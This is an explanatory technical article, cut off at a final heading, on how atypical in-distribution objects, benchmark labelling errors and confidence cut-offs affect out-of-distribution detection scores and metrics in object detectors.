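# How atypical in-distribution samples affect out-of-distribution detection scores in object detection

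## How does a detector flag an object of an unknown class?

An object detector is a neural network that draws a box around each object it finds in an image and gives each box a class, such as car, bird or bottle. It learns a fixed list of classes from labelled images. Members of those classes are in-distribution (ID) objects, and anything else, such as a moose or a pizza, is an out-of-distribution (OOD) object. The detector has no class for OOD objects. Often it draws no box around them, but at other times it draws one and assigns the nearest class it has, sometimes with high confidence. *VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows a driving detector making a confident prediction for a moose.

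Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection adds a second check after the detector. The check gives every box an OOD score and flags the box if the score is high enough. But an atypical member of a known class, such as a bird of rare shape or colour, can score higher than many objects of unknown classes. Because the check has to pass nearly all known objects, a few such birds can raise the threshold for every box. How far they raise it depends on what information the check uses from each box and on how researchers evaluate the check.

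### From image to box

*Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) uses a photograph of a giraffe as one of its examples. The detector is Faster R-CNN, a widely used design from 2015, and its known classes include horse but not giraffe.

The image goes through the backbone, a deep network (here ResNet-50) that turns pixels into a coarse grid of features. Each position in the grid holds 2,048 numbers describing that part of the image. Further layers adapt these features to objects of different sizes, and a proposal stage picks out regions that probably contain an object. For each region, the detector pools the features inside it and passes them through two more layers to produce a single feature vector. A last layer uses that vector to compute one raw number per class, called the class logit. The softmax function then converts the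 logits into probabilities that add up to one, including a probability for "background".

According to Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, detectors typically produce around a thousand predictions per image. A confidence cut-off removes nearly all of them, and Faster R-CNN also discards near-duplicate boxes. Each remaining box, with its class and confidence, is a detection. Lee and colleagues use the cut-off that best balances missed objects against wrong boxes on ID validation images, which is 0.5728 for one of their two training datasets and 0.4006 for the other. The detector labels the giraffe a horse with confidence 0.96, well above both cut-offs, so the box is kept.

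Other detector families differ in what they leave behind for a check to read:

- Faster R-CNN supplies a softmax output and a separate feature vector for every box, so almost any score will run on it.
- The original YOLO design predicts from a grid of cells, each with class scores and an "objectness" score for whether anything of interest is there; *YolOOD* (2022), an OOD method modelled on it, multiplies the two. The later YOLOv8 has no final layer of features belonging to one box, which rules out the usual feature-based scores.
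- The DETR family predicts boxes and classes directly in a single pass, as *OD-VIRAT* (2025) describes, and keeps a feature vector for each prediction. Its variant Deformable DETR gives each class a separate probability, however, and these need not add up to one. Lee and colleagues therefore leave out the softmax and energy scores for that detector.

### From box to OOD score

A post-hoc score is computed from a trained detector without retraining it. Some post-hoc scores use the detector's outputs. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest class probability, and a low value counts as evidence that the object is OOD. The energy score combines all the class logits into one number. Other scores use the detector's features. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a feature vector is from the nearest class average, and the kNN distance measures how far it is from its k-th nearest neighbour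 among stored training examples.

The giraffe's largest class probability is 0.96, for horse, so a score based on that probability would treat it as an ordinary horse. Lee and colleagues' score, PLUM, instead measures a Mahalanobis distance on the backbone features and ranks it among the distances of known objects whose boxes have a similar size and the same contact with the image border. The giraffe lies farther out than about 99.8% of the known objects it is compared with, while a real horse in the same illustration lies farther out than only about 8%.

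Montoya and colleagues warn against confusing two cut-offs. The detector's confidence cut-off determines whether a box exists. The OOD check then flags a detection if its OOD score is at or above a separate threshold; otherwise, the detection keeps its predicted class. Du and colleagues describe the usual way of choosing this threshold, which is to set it so that a high share of ID data, typically 95%, passes without a flag. This requires no examples of unknown objects, only the known objects that the detector boxed. An unusual bird that falls below the confidence cut-off gets no box, so it doesn't affect the threshold.

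From here on, a higher OOD score means that a detection is more likely to be OOD. Du et al., Montoya et al. and Lee et al. use the opposite convention, with higher scores for ID detections. Reversing the sign doesn't change the ranking of detections from ID to OOD or any of the results.

### The measures, on invented scores

Suppose a check has scored 20 ID detections and 5 OOD detections, and the threshold is 40.

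| Detections | OOD scores, in order | Accepted as ID | Flagged as OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ID | 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 16, 17, 18, 19, 20, 21, 22, 23, 24, 25, 26, 28, 33, 41 | 19 | 1 |
| 5 OOD | 27, 31, 43, 46, 52 | 2 | 3 |

ID recall is the share of ID detections that the check accepts, here 19 out of 20, or 95%. The remaining detection, which scored 41, is a false alarm because the check flags a known object as unknown.

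FPR95 is the share of OOD detections wrongly accepted as ID when the threshold keeps 95% of the ID detections, so lower is better. Two of the five OOD detections, with scores of 27 and 31, are accepted, so FPR95 is 40%.

AUROC needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD detection has a higher score than a randomly chosen ID detection. The table contains 100 such pairs. The OOD detection with a score of 27 outscores 17 of the ID detections, the one with 31 outscores 18, and each of the other three outscores all 20. The OOD detection therefore scores higher in 95 of the 100 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.95, which papers often print as 95. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

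FPR95 can confuse newcomers because FPR stands for "false positive rate", and a false positive usually means a false alarm. Here the positive class is ID, so a false positive is an unknown object accepted as known, as *SAM3-O2D2* (Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt, 2026) explains. In the table, the OOD detections at 27 and 31 are false positives, and the false alarm at 41 is a false negative. A lower FPR95 does not mean fewer false alarms, because the 95% rule already fixes their share at 5%.

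Two scores can also have nearly the same AUROC but very different FPR95. In one of Lee and colleagues' comparisons, MSP has an AUROC of 83.20 and energy 83.55, but their FPR95 values are 72.04% and 57.40%. Of the 1,216 OOD detections in that test, MSP misses 876 and energy misses 698. AUROC averages over every pair of ID and OOD detections, whereas FPR95 depends on where the threshold falls among the highest-scoring ID detections, which is where one would expect to find atypical samples.

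### The benchmark

Most of the published numbers come from a single benchmark, which Du and colleagues introduced together with VOS, a method that trains a detector on artificial outliers. The known objects come from two datasets. PASCAL-VOC contains everyday photographs with 20 classes, such as person, car, bird, dining table and potted plant, and BDD100K contains driving scenes with ten classes, such as pedestrian, truck and traffic sign. The unknown objects come from subsets of two large general collections, MS-COCO and OpenImages. Du and colleagues checked these subsets by hand and removed any image that showed a known class.

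Each detection is labelled ID or OOD according to the image it comes from, and nobody inspects the individual boxes. A box drawn around a patch of shadow on an OOD image therefore counts as an OOD detection. This rule needs no labelled boxes on the OOD images, but it works only if those images contain no objects of known classes, and Montoya and colleagues found people and dining tables in some of them.

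The table below sets the image counts that Du and colleagues give beside the detections that Lee and colleagues obtained with Faster R-CNN.

| Known classes from | ID test images | ID detections | Unknown objects from | OOD images | OOD detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-VOC | 4,952 | 17,155 | MS-COCO | 930 | 1,216 |
| PASCAL-VOC | 4,952 | 17,155 | OpenImages | 1,761 | 2,171 |
| BDD100K | 10,000 | 206,339 | MS-COCO | 1,880 | 2,382 |
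| BDD100K | 10,000 | 206,339 | OpenImages | 1,761 | 1,312 |

The benchmarks contain far more ID detections than OOD detections. This imbalance does not bias FPR95 or AUROC, because both are computed from proportions, but it means that a small percentage of ID detections can be many boxes. The 5% of ID detections beyond the threshold amount to about 858 boxes on PASCAL-VOC and about 10,300 on BDD100K. The BDD100K figure is more than four times the number of OOD detections in the whole MS-COCO test. The imbalance results from how the benchmark was put together and does not indicate how often a car would meet an unknown object. Still, the tail of known objects is large enough that it could include many unusual specimens, bad boxes and mistakes.

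Görnhardt and colleagues, writing in September 2026, still use the benchmark's four datasets but check detections differently. They pass the detector's predicted class to a second model, SAM3, which finds objects from a text prompt. If the detector labels an elephant as a cow and SAM3 finds no cow there, the method flags the elephant. Their main comparison uses only the first 400 images of PASCAL-VOC, MS-COCO and OpenImages and the first 200 of BDD100K, to bring the object counts closer together. Methods that retrain the detector also produce their own detections. Two papers can therefore both report FPR95 "on PASCAL-VOC against MS-COCO" after scoring different boxes, so small differences between their figures deserve little weight.

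### Objects that never get a box

All of these metrics begin with a detection. If the detector draws no box around an unknown object, there is nothing to score, and the object drops out of the evaluation without costing the method anything. Montoya and colleagues make this their main complaint. They counted the OOD images on which Faster R-CNN made no prediction at all:

| Known classes from | MS-COCO images with no prediction | OpenImages images with no prediction |
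|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-VOC | 35.81% | 27.43% |
| BDD100K | 45.27% | 59.23% |

In the worst case, then, the published error rates are based on about 40% of the images. Even those images may contribute detections that are not of the unknown objects. In one example, the detector misses the camels in the picture and draws a box for a car that is not there, and the metrics include that false detection.

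Montoya and colleagues removed the images with known classes, added new images and compared the detector's boxes with the labelled unknown objects. They sorted each unknown object into one of three outcomes: the check flags it, the check lets it pass as a known class, or no box overlaps it enough to count as a match. They tested the energy score on Faster R-CNN with PASCAL-VOC classes, using MS-COCO images of things that resemble those classes, such as zebras and bears. The check flagged 24.8% of the unknown objects and let 16.0% pass. By their definitions, the remaining 59% or so had no matching box. With BDD100K classes, the check flagged 3.0% and let 2.0% pass, so about 95% had no matching box.

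A score can have a good FPR95 even when most unknown objects are missed. LaRD, a score computed from features in the middle of the network, reached an FPR95 of 15.8% on the same BDD100K test against MS-COCO, one of the best results there, but it found only 4.2% of the labelled unknown objects.

Whether it is a fault to score only the boxes a detector draws depends partly on what the check is for. Du and colleagues aim to make sure that a box, once drawn, holds a known object, and they state that generating boxes for unknown objects is not their focus. Scoring only the boxes is reasonable for that aim. Montoya and colleagues keep AUROC and FPR95 because their own measures depend on complete labels, and would count it as an error when the check correctly flags an unknown object that nobody labelled. In *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and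 Calibration*, however, Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023) call the prevailing way of testing OOD detection in detectors improper and ask for reliable uncertainty estimates for the entire scene.

Box-level metrics are the relevant ones for atypical ID objects, because these objects harm OOD detection by getting a box and a high OOD score. When an atypical bird raises the threshold, more unknown objects pass the check, but only ones the detector had already boxed; any camels it didn't box are missed at every threshold. Montoya and colleagues suggest lowering the confidence cut-off so that more unknown objects reach the check. That would presumably also send more low-confidence known objects to the check, including some atypical ones.

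## What is an atypical in-distribution object, and what can be mistaken for one?

An atypical ID object belongs to a known class, but its appearance or features lie far from those of most of the class. Membership depends on the dataset's annotation rules, which are not always based on appearance. Hays's lecture slides *Data Sets and Crowdsourcing* reproduce the PASCAL-VOC 2011 guidelines, under which a unicycle is labelled as a bicycle, a pedalo as a boat and a feeding bottle as a bottle. The same guidelines exclude helicopters from the aeroplane class, trams from both the bus and train classes, and lions from the cat class, which covers house cats. An OOD check should therefore accept the unicycle and flag the tram, although the tram probably looks more like a train than the unicycle looks like most bicycles.

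"Atypical" can mean that an object looks odd to people, that the detector's features place it far from its class, or that the training images contain few objects like it. These properties often occur together, because a detector has had little chance to learn shapes that are rare in its training images, but not always. Lee and colleagues show an ordinary aeroplane in a small box that a Mahalanobis score rejects when one threshold applies to boxes of all sizes. A bird of an unusual colour could have features close to those of other birds if the features mostly encode shape. A feature-based score directly uses only the object's position in feature space, so people cannot tell from a photograph alone whether an object is atypical for a given detector.

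### A measure of atypicality

Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, take the idea from psychology, where a dove or a sparrow is a typical bird and a penguin an atypical one. They define the atypicality of an input x as

a(x) = −log [ the largest P(x | y) over all known classes y ]

where P(x | y) is the probability density of x among the members of class y. If x would be a rare sight in every class, all the densities are small and a(x) is large.

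Nobody knows these densities for real images, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues estimate them from the features in the network's penultimate layer, the last one before the logits. They model each class as a Gaussian cloud around its own mean and give all the clouds the same spread. The logarithm of such a density is minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance, plus a term that is the same for every class. The definition then becomes

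a(x) = ½ × (Mahalanobis distance from x to the nearest class mean)² + constant

Ranking objects by this atypicality therefore gives the same order as ranking them by a Mahalanobis OOD score on the same features. An ID object with a high Mahalanobis score is atypical by definition, so we would learn nothing from finding that atypical objects have high Mahalanobis scores. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also try the distance to the nearest neighbours, which has the same relation to a kNN score. An informative test needs a judgement of atypicality from another source, such as a person or a different network.

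The formula also uses the nearest class, which may not be the object's own. A cow that resembles a horse may be far from the other cows but still get a low atypicality because it is close to the horses.

A second measure, class atypicality, measures how rare an object's class is in the training data. It is defined as −log P(y), where P(y) is the share of examples that belong to class y. The 2007 training images of PASCAL-VOC contain 12,608 labelled objects, of which 4,690 are people and 215 are dining tables. With natural logarithms, the class atypicality is about 1.0 for a person and 4.1 for a dining table. Every dining table has the same value, however unusual it is, so class atypicality can be high for objects that all look alike and low for a very unusual member of a common class such as "person".

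Yuksekgonul and colleagues sorted inputs into equal-sized groups from typical to atypical and measured accuracy and calibration in each. A well-calibrated classifier is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. Accuracy and calibration both worsened as the inputs became more atypical, and among predictions made with similar confidence, the atypical ones were wrong more often. The researchers also prove that overconfidence grows with atypicality for a simple logistic model on Gaussian data. Their experiments used classifiers of whole images and of text, so they do not directly measure how atypicality affects a detector's predictions, in which the box may be wrong as well as the class.

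Low confidence and atypicality are separate properties in this account. A picture that could equally well show a hog or a comic book gets low confidence, even though the training data contain many pictures like it. If the training data contain nothing like a toy hog, the network can still classify one with high confidence. An unusual object may therefore pass a check based on confidence but fail one based on distance.

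### "ID outliers" in object detection

In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, Wu, He and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to the evaluation of OOD checks. They call visually atypical members of a known class "ID outliers", such as birds from PASCAL-VOC with rare shapes or colours. They report that such objects sometimes score higher than most real OOD objects, which raises the threshold.

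The outliers are described by their appearance but selected with a box-plot rule on feature distances within each class. The label "atypical" therefore covers both unusual appearance and large feature distance. Objects chosen for their large distances will tend to have large kNN distances, so the selection partly explains the kNN result. The MSP result is more informative because MSP does not use distances.

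A rule based on distance alone has another limit. It would pick out a camel that the detector calls a horse as readily as it would pick out a strange horse. Several kinds of box can end up with a high OOD score on an ID image, or with a misleading label, without being atypical ID objects:

| What the box holds | Image set | Benchmark label | True status | Effect on the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
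| An unusual bird, called "bird" | ID | ID | ID | A high score helps raise the threshold |
| A camel, called "horse" | ID | ID | OOD | A high score helps raise the threshold |
| A car, called "car" | OOD | OOD | ID | The threshold stays put, but accepting the car counts as an error |
| A patch of shadow, or part of a chair | ID | ID | No object, or a badly boxed one | A high score helps raise the threshold |
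| A cow, called "horse" | ID | ID | ID, with the wrong class | A high score helps raise the threshold |

### Unknown objects in ID images

The camel is an example of what Wu and colleagues call a Type 2 issue: an ID image contains an unlabelled OOD object, and the detector draws a box around it. If the check flags the camel, the flag is correct, but the benchmark counts it as a false alarm. Enough of these objects can use up the 5% allowance and push the threshold upward. Wu and colleagues address this by labelling such objects as OOD, so that flags on them count as correct.

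The detector they study makes nearly 20,000 predictions on PASCAL-VOC and nearly 200,000 on BDD100K, too many to inspect by hand. They instead ran a pre-trained detector over the ID test images and counted the objects that it placed outside the known classes:

| ID test set | Known objects found | OOD objects found | Images with at least one OOD object |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-VOC | 12,648 | 746 | 430 (8.69%) |
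| BDD100K | 185,945 | 8,129 | 1,652 (16.52%) |

OOD objects make up about 5.6% of the objects the pre-trained detector found on PASCAL-VOC and 4.2% on BDD100K. Those shares are close to the 5% of ID detections that lie beyond the threshold, so in the extreme case unlabelled OOD objects could account for most of that tail. But an object contributes to that tail only if the detector under test also boxes it and the check gives the box a high score. The counts are also estimates, because the pre-trained detector misses some objects and misclassifies others.

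A missing label is also weak evidence that an object is OOD. The guidelines in Hays tell annotators to skip cartoons, as well as any object that is very small, that they are unsure how to identify, or that is so hidden (less than 10–20% visible) that they can't be sure of its class. An ID image can therefore contain a distant bird with no label. One alternative remedy, which Wu and colleagues mention, is to count every unlabelled object as OOD. The distant bird would then count as an unknown object, and the check would score better for flagging it.

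Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, provide some evidence from image classification on how high the hidden OOD objects would score. They looked for unknown objects in the ImageNet-1k validation set, a standard collection of 50,000 images in 1,000 classes. An earlier project had relabelled the whole set and left 2,597 images without a class. Two annotators judged each of these images using a description from a language model, a reverse image search, its original label and the known classes most likely to be confused with it. A third annotator joined them where they disagreed.

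They confirmed 655 images as OOD, including one of a Denison barb, a fish that had been labeled "electric ray". Another 962 images contained an object of a known class, and 980 remained ambiguous. The 655 OOD images became a new test set.

This OOD set is hard to detect. With EVA02-L, a strong image classifier, the best of 21 scores had an FPR95 of 65.0%, compared with 16.9% on NINCO, a cleaned set of OOD images from outside ImageNet. This difficulty is to be expected, because human annotators had already labelled these objects as known classes. If the images had stayed in the ID set, about 35% of them, or 229 images, would have scored beyond the threshold. OOD images would then have made up roughly 9% of the set's 5% tail, which is about 2,450 images, but only 1.3% of the whole set.

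On this evidence, hidden OOD objects are overrepresented in the tail but do not necessarily make up all of it. The figure does not apply directly to PASCAL-VOC, because those ImageNet images had wrong labels, whereas a camel in a PASCAL-VOC image has no label. The detector may still draw a box around the camel, even though no annotator would have mistaken it for a horse.

### Known objects in OOD images

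A Type 1 error is the reverse case, an ID object in an image from the OOD set. The benchmark labels detections by image, so if the detector correctly finds a car in such an image and the check correctly accepts it, the benchmark counts the car as an unknown object that the check missed.

This error raises FPR95 because the OOD set then includes boxes that should pass the threshold. The threshold doesn't change because it depends only on the ID images. In the earlier invented example, two of the five OOD detections passed. If one of those two is actually a known car and is removed from the OOD set, one of the remaining four passes, and FPR95 falls from 40% to 25%. Wu and colleagues point out that such errors penalize a better detector more, because it finds more of the known objects.

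A detector trained on OpenImages V7, which has more than 500 categories, found 220 ID objects in 104 of the 1,852 OpenImages test images. ID objects made up an estimated 12.75% of the detections in the PASCAL-VOC task and 13.77% in the BDD100K task. Including the images containing ID objects inflated FPR95 by 9.85 percentage points for PASCAL-VOC and 5.58 for BDD100K.

The known objects probably do not account for all of the 9.85 points. Even if 12.75% of the OOD detections are really ID and the check accepts all of them, they can inflate FPR95 by 9.85 points only if the corrected FPR95 is below about 23%. All the checks that Wu and colleagues test on this pairing have a much higher FPR95. Removing a whole image also removes any other boxes on it, which may explain part of the difference.

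Montoya and colleagues checked the OOD images by hand and found known classes that Du and colleagues' screening had missed. They counted 106 images with people or parts of people, 142 with dining tables and 4 with other known classes. The tables were easy to miss because the existing labels covered the spoons, glasses and food on them. For BDD100K, they had to remove only images with people, and they kept 1,695 of the 1,761 OpenImages images. The 3.7% they removed is somewhat less than the 5.6% in which Wu and colleagues' detector found a known object.

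The two checks reported different totals and started from slightly different numbers of images. Wu and colleagues also illustrate the error with cars, which are not among the overlapping classes that Montoya and colleagues list. The exact size of the Type 1 error is uncertain, but both groups found it using separate methods.

### False boxes and wrong classes

The benchmark counts a box on an ID image as ID even if the box doesn't contain a known object. The PASCAL-VOC test images contain 12,032 labelled objects, excluding those the organisers marked as difficult. Lee and colleagues obtained 17,155 detections on the same images. If each labelled object is matched to at most one detection, at least 5,123 detections (30%) are left over. Some of these cover the difficult objects. The others are second boxes on an object, boxes on background or boxes on things outside the 20 classes.

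These boxes may not all score high, but there are many of them compared with the roughly 858 detections in the 5% tail. A high score on a patch of background is not evidence about unusual birds.

A box can also hold a known object but fit it badly. Lee and colleagues call the offset between box and object the placement, and they tested its effect by shifting the boxes at random. They measured each shift by intersection over union (IoU), the area that the old and new boxes share divided by the total area they cover. At a mean IoU of 0.64, PLUM lost at most 0.6 points of AUROC. Poorly fitting boxes therefore do little harm to this score on average, though the scores of a few boxes could still have moved into the tail. PLUM averages the features over the box, which discards where the object sits inside it. Lee and colleagues note that a detector's fully connected layers are more sensitive to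 that layout, so scores that use those layers may react more strongly. Box size and contact with the image border can also change the score of an ordinary object.

The last lookalike is a known object that the detector assigns to the wrong known class. *Out-of-Distribution Identification* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced FOOD-ID, a method that treats such mistakes as OOD. If a detector knows both cows and horses but labels a cow as a horse, the cow is a "confusing-category" object. If a detector has no sheep class and labels a sheep as a dog, the sheep is an "unknown-category" object. The paper places confusing-category objects in the low-probability regions of a known class, which is close to the definition of an atypical ID object.

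FOOD-ID estimates how likely the object's features are under each known class. It flags the object if the most likely class differs from the detector's class, or if no class stands out clearly enough. To test it on PASCAL-VOC, Li and colleagues trained on 15 of the 20 classes and compared each detection with the labelled boxes. They counted a detection as correct if its IoU with an object of the predicted class exceeded 0.5, and as an OOD false detection if its IoU with an object of another class did. They excluded the remaining boxes, mostly background and duplicates, when measuring how well the method separates correct detections from OOD false detections.

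If FOOD-ID flags a cow misclassified as a horse, Li and colleagues therefore count the flag as a success, but it is a false alarm in Du and colleagues' benchmark. The flag is useful to Li and colleagues because they want to send doubtful detections to a person for review, but it is an error in a check meant only to determine whether an object belongs to any known class.

A cow that a detector misclassifies as a horse is not necessarily atypical, since the detector may misclassify an ordinary cow that is half hidden or badly lit. But if detectors are less accurate on atypical inputs, as classifiers are, they will also misclassify some of the most atypical cows.

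### The penguin

Wu and colleagues illustrate the Type 2 issue with penguins and camels, which they describe as OOD objects in ID images. The camel is OOD because PASCAL-VOC has no class for it, but the penguin belongs to the class "bird". The guidelines that Hays reproduces describe this class as "All birds", with no exceptions, whereas they exclude lions from cats and wolves from dogs. These guidelines are from 2011 and the test images are from the 2007 edition, but that edition also has the class "bird" and seems unlikely to have excluded penguins.

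A penguin is an atypical ID object when PASCAL-VOC is the ID dataset, much like the unusually shaped birds that Wu and colleagues show as ID outliers. It would be OOD for a detector trained on BDD100K, whose ten classes of road objects include no birds.

The penguin is a bird, so the detector's label "bird" is correct and flagging the penguin as OOD is a false alarm. Relabelling it as OOD would make the benchmark count the rejection of a known object as correct. If the penguin were OOD, the flag would be correct and relabelling would repair the benchmark. In both cases, a high score on the penguin helps raise the threshold, so the threshold alone doesn't show which kind of object is responsible.

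The mistake may also affect the Type 2 estimates. A labelling model with hundreds of categories can give a penguin a more specific name than "bird", and unless someone maps that name back to the broader class, the penguin is counted as OOD. Some of the 746 objects on PASCAL-VOC could therefore be atypical ID objects. Human reviewers make similar errors. Rozumnyi and colleagues examined 474 ImageNet images that the earlier relabelling project had placed outside every known class, and found a valid known object in 197 (42%).

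## Why do softmax confidence and energy sometimes rate an unusual object as unknown?

A detector can correctly label a penguin "bird" and still produce logits for it that resemble those of an unknown object. Softmax confidence and energy use only the logits, so a low bird logit makes a box more likely to be rated unknown, whether it contains an unusual bird or no bird.

### The four scores

The detector's last layer computes each class logit z as a weighted sum of the box's features plus a constant. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed MSP as a simple test for unknown inputs. As an OOD score, it is

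MSP score = −max over k of [ exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j) ]

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use only the denominator of that fraction:

energy score = −log Σ_j exp(z_j)

Their full formula also includes a temperature, which is 1 here. The largest logit dominates the sum, so the energy score is usually close to minus that logit. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) introduces the maximum logit score, which is exactly minus the largest logit.

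*Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced SCALE, which multiplies all of an input's features by one factor before computing the energy score. The factor is exp(r), where r is the sum of all the features divided by the sum of the largest ones. If the largest features make up 80% of the total, r is 1.25 and the factor is about 3.5. If they make up 95%, the factor is about 2.9. Known images tend to spread their activity over more features, so SCALE usually amplifies their logits more. *AdaSCALE* (2025), which proposes a successor, ranked SCALE as the best existing method for ResNet-50 classifiers.

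Liu and colleagues show that the logarithm of the largest softmax probability (MSP) equals the largest logit plus the energy score. MSP therefore depends only on the gaps between logits, while energy also depends on their overall level. Adding 5 to every logit leaves MSP unchanged and lowers the energy score by 5.

### A kiwi and a bat

A hypothetical detector has three classes, bird, dog and car, and gives a typical bird the logits (10, 2, 1). In this example, visible wings add 6 to the bird logit, subtract 1 from the dog logit and leave the car logit unchanged. A kiwi's wings are too small to see, so its logits are (4, 3, 1). The lower bird logit and higher dog logit make its logits smaller overall and more even than a typical bird's. A bat has wings but belongs to none of the three classes, and its logits are (6, 1, 0).

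| Object | Logits (bird, dog, car) | Largest probability | Log-sum-exp | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical bird (ID) | 10, 2, 1 | 0.9995 | 10.0 | −10.0 |
| Kiwi (atypical ID) | 4, 3, 1 | 0.71 | 4.3 | −4.3 |
| Bat (OOD) | 6, 1, 0 | 0.99 | 6.0 | −6.0 |

MSP, energy and maximum logit all rate the kiwi as more likely to be unknown than the bat, so any threshold that accepts the kiwi also accepts the bat. A real network's features rarely correspond to named parts such as wings, but the same arithmetic applies to any feature that raises one class's logit and lowers another's.

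Liu and colleagues explain that familiar objects usually get low energy scores because each training step raises the logit of the correct class and lowers the others, which on balance lowers energy on the training data. This effect is indirect, because the training loss depends only on the differences between logits. If the logits could move freely, a step on one image would be guaranteed to lower its energy only once the correct class had at least half the probability. Training on an image of a strange bird that the network confidently took for a dog would at first raise the image's energy.

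The kiwi's high score fits the familiarity hypothesis. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) write in *COSTARR* that existing methods for rejecting unknown classes detect novelty by the absence of familiar features. On this account, the kiwi's missing wings raise its score. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) describes the opposite error, in which such methods consistently miss anomalies whose novelty lies in features that the network does not capture well. The bat's leathery skin, for example, may be obvious to a person but have almost no effect on the three logits. Rabinowitz and colleagues suggest that small weights learned in training suppress information that could separate known from unknown classes.

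Unknown objects can also produce strong features. *AdaSCALE* credits earlier work on a method called ReAct with finding abnormally high activations in OOD inputs. ReAct clips these activations before scoring. Without clipping, they could raise the bat's bird logit well above 6 and make the bat look even more familiar.

Hendrycks and Gimpel observed this reversal in a classifier of handwritten digits, which was less confident on average about the digits it misread than about typeface letters, which belong to none of its classes. The misread digits, which were not necessarily atypical, made up 1.69% of the test digits and received an average top probability of 86%, compared with 92% for the letters. The usual order held for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, where the averages were 80% for misclassified images and 72% for unknown scenes.

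### Where MSP and energy disagree

Logits of (9, 9, 1) give a largest probability of only 0.50, so the detection looks doubtful under MSP. The energy score, however, is −9.7, almost as low as the typical bird's. A box around a rider might produce logits like these because it also contains much of the horse, so "person" and "horse" both fit even though nothing in the box is unfamiliar.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the same problem in classifiers with many similar classes, where an ordinary image can get a low top probability because its exact class is hard to determine. Replacing MSP with maximum logit raised the average AUROC from 76.0 to 85.8 on Places365, a set of scene photographs with many overlapping classes, but only from 90.08 to 90.22 on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are fairly distinct. PASCAL-VOC has only 20 classes, but they include cow, horse and sheep, so some of the known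 objects with the lowest MSP may be ordinary animals.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested known images that human annotators had given more than one valid label. Scores based on logits separated these images from unknown ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers conclude that such scores measure uncertainty about which known class applies rather than whether any does. They count energy among these scores, so energy probably handles real ambiguous images less well than the (9, 9, 1) example suggests. One reason may be that two objects in one image each activate their features less strongly than either would alone.

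Logits of (3, −4, −4) produce the opposite disagreement. The largest probability is 0.998, so MSP accepts the object, but the energy score is −3.0, higher than the kiwi's. A faint silhouette of a bird could have such logits if it showed few bird features and nothing that suggested a dog or a car. Energy would then wrongly flag the bird as unknown, while MSP would not.

Energy's sensitivity to the overall level of the logits is useful when the object really is unknown. Liu and colleagues compare a CIFAR-10 image with a photograph of a house number from SVHN, an OOD set for that classifier. The largest softmax probabilities are almost equal, at 1.0 and 0.99, while the energy scores are further apart, at −11.19 and −7.11. The advantage is less clear over the whole of SVHN, where energy has a better FPR95 than MSP (35.59% against 48.49%) but a slightly worse AUROC (90.96 against 91.89).

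### Detectors with sigmoid heads

Deformable DETR and recent YOLO versions such as YOLOv8 pass each logit through its own sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), instead of a softmax, and learn a separate yes-or-no classification for each class. This training sets the value of each logit without using the differences between logits, but MSP depends only on those differences.

Suppose a detector with a sigmoid head gives an object the logits (−3, −6, −7). The class probabilities are about 5%, 0.2% and 0.1%, so the head rejects all three classes, but softmax on the same logits gives the first class 94%. With the logits (4, 4, −5), the sigmoid gives the first two classes 98% each, while softmax gives them 50% each. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) can therefore misjudge an object on such a detector even when the sigmoid probabilities are sensible.

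Hendrycks and colleagues measured the effect of this mismatch on image classifiers they had trained with sigmoids, so that one image could have several labels. Maximum logit reached an AUROC of 90.3 with MS-COCO as the ID set. Applying a softmax to the same logits to compute MSP caused a 19.6% drop. Maximum logit suits these heads because it ranks objects in the same order as the largest sigmoid probability. Energy also depends on the level of the logits and would rank the two invented objects sensibly, but its derivation assumes a softmax classifier. If MSP gives a known object a high OOD score on a YOLO detector, the sigmoid head may be partly responsible, and the object need not be atypical.

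### Known objects that the cut-off removes

In the Faster R-CNN tests by Lee and colleagues, the confidence cut-off applies to the largest softmax probability of any object class, which is essentially the quantity that MSP then uses. The kiwi, at 0.71, would pass the PASCAL-VOC cut-off of 0.5728. That cut-off would remove the rider, at 0.50, but the BDD100K cut-off of 0.4006 would keep it. The silhouette easily passes both cut-offs, so it remains a problem for the energy score.

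The published error rates may leave out the most atypical known objects, because a bird that scores below the cut-off gets no box. Montoya and colleagues counted images without detections only for unknown objects, so we can't use their count to estimate how many unusual known objects are left out.

The cut-off doesn't necessarily improve MSP's results, because it also removes unknown objects with low confidence, which MSP would flag most easily. MSP then has to separate the remaining detections using the same number that was used to filter them. This may be one reason it does worse than energy in Lee and colleagues' tests, but checking this would require an evaluation at several cut-offs.

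Studies also set the cut-off differently. Montoya and colleagues choose the value that gives the detector its best average precision on the ID test set. For Deformable DETR, Lee and colleagues keep every prediction with a sigmoid probability above 0.1, so one predicted box can count under several classes. A sigmoid of 0.1 and a softmax of 0.57 are not on the same scale, but such a low cut-off probably keeps more of the known objects detected with low confidence.

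### Does learning unusual examples weaken the check?

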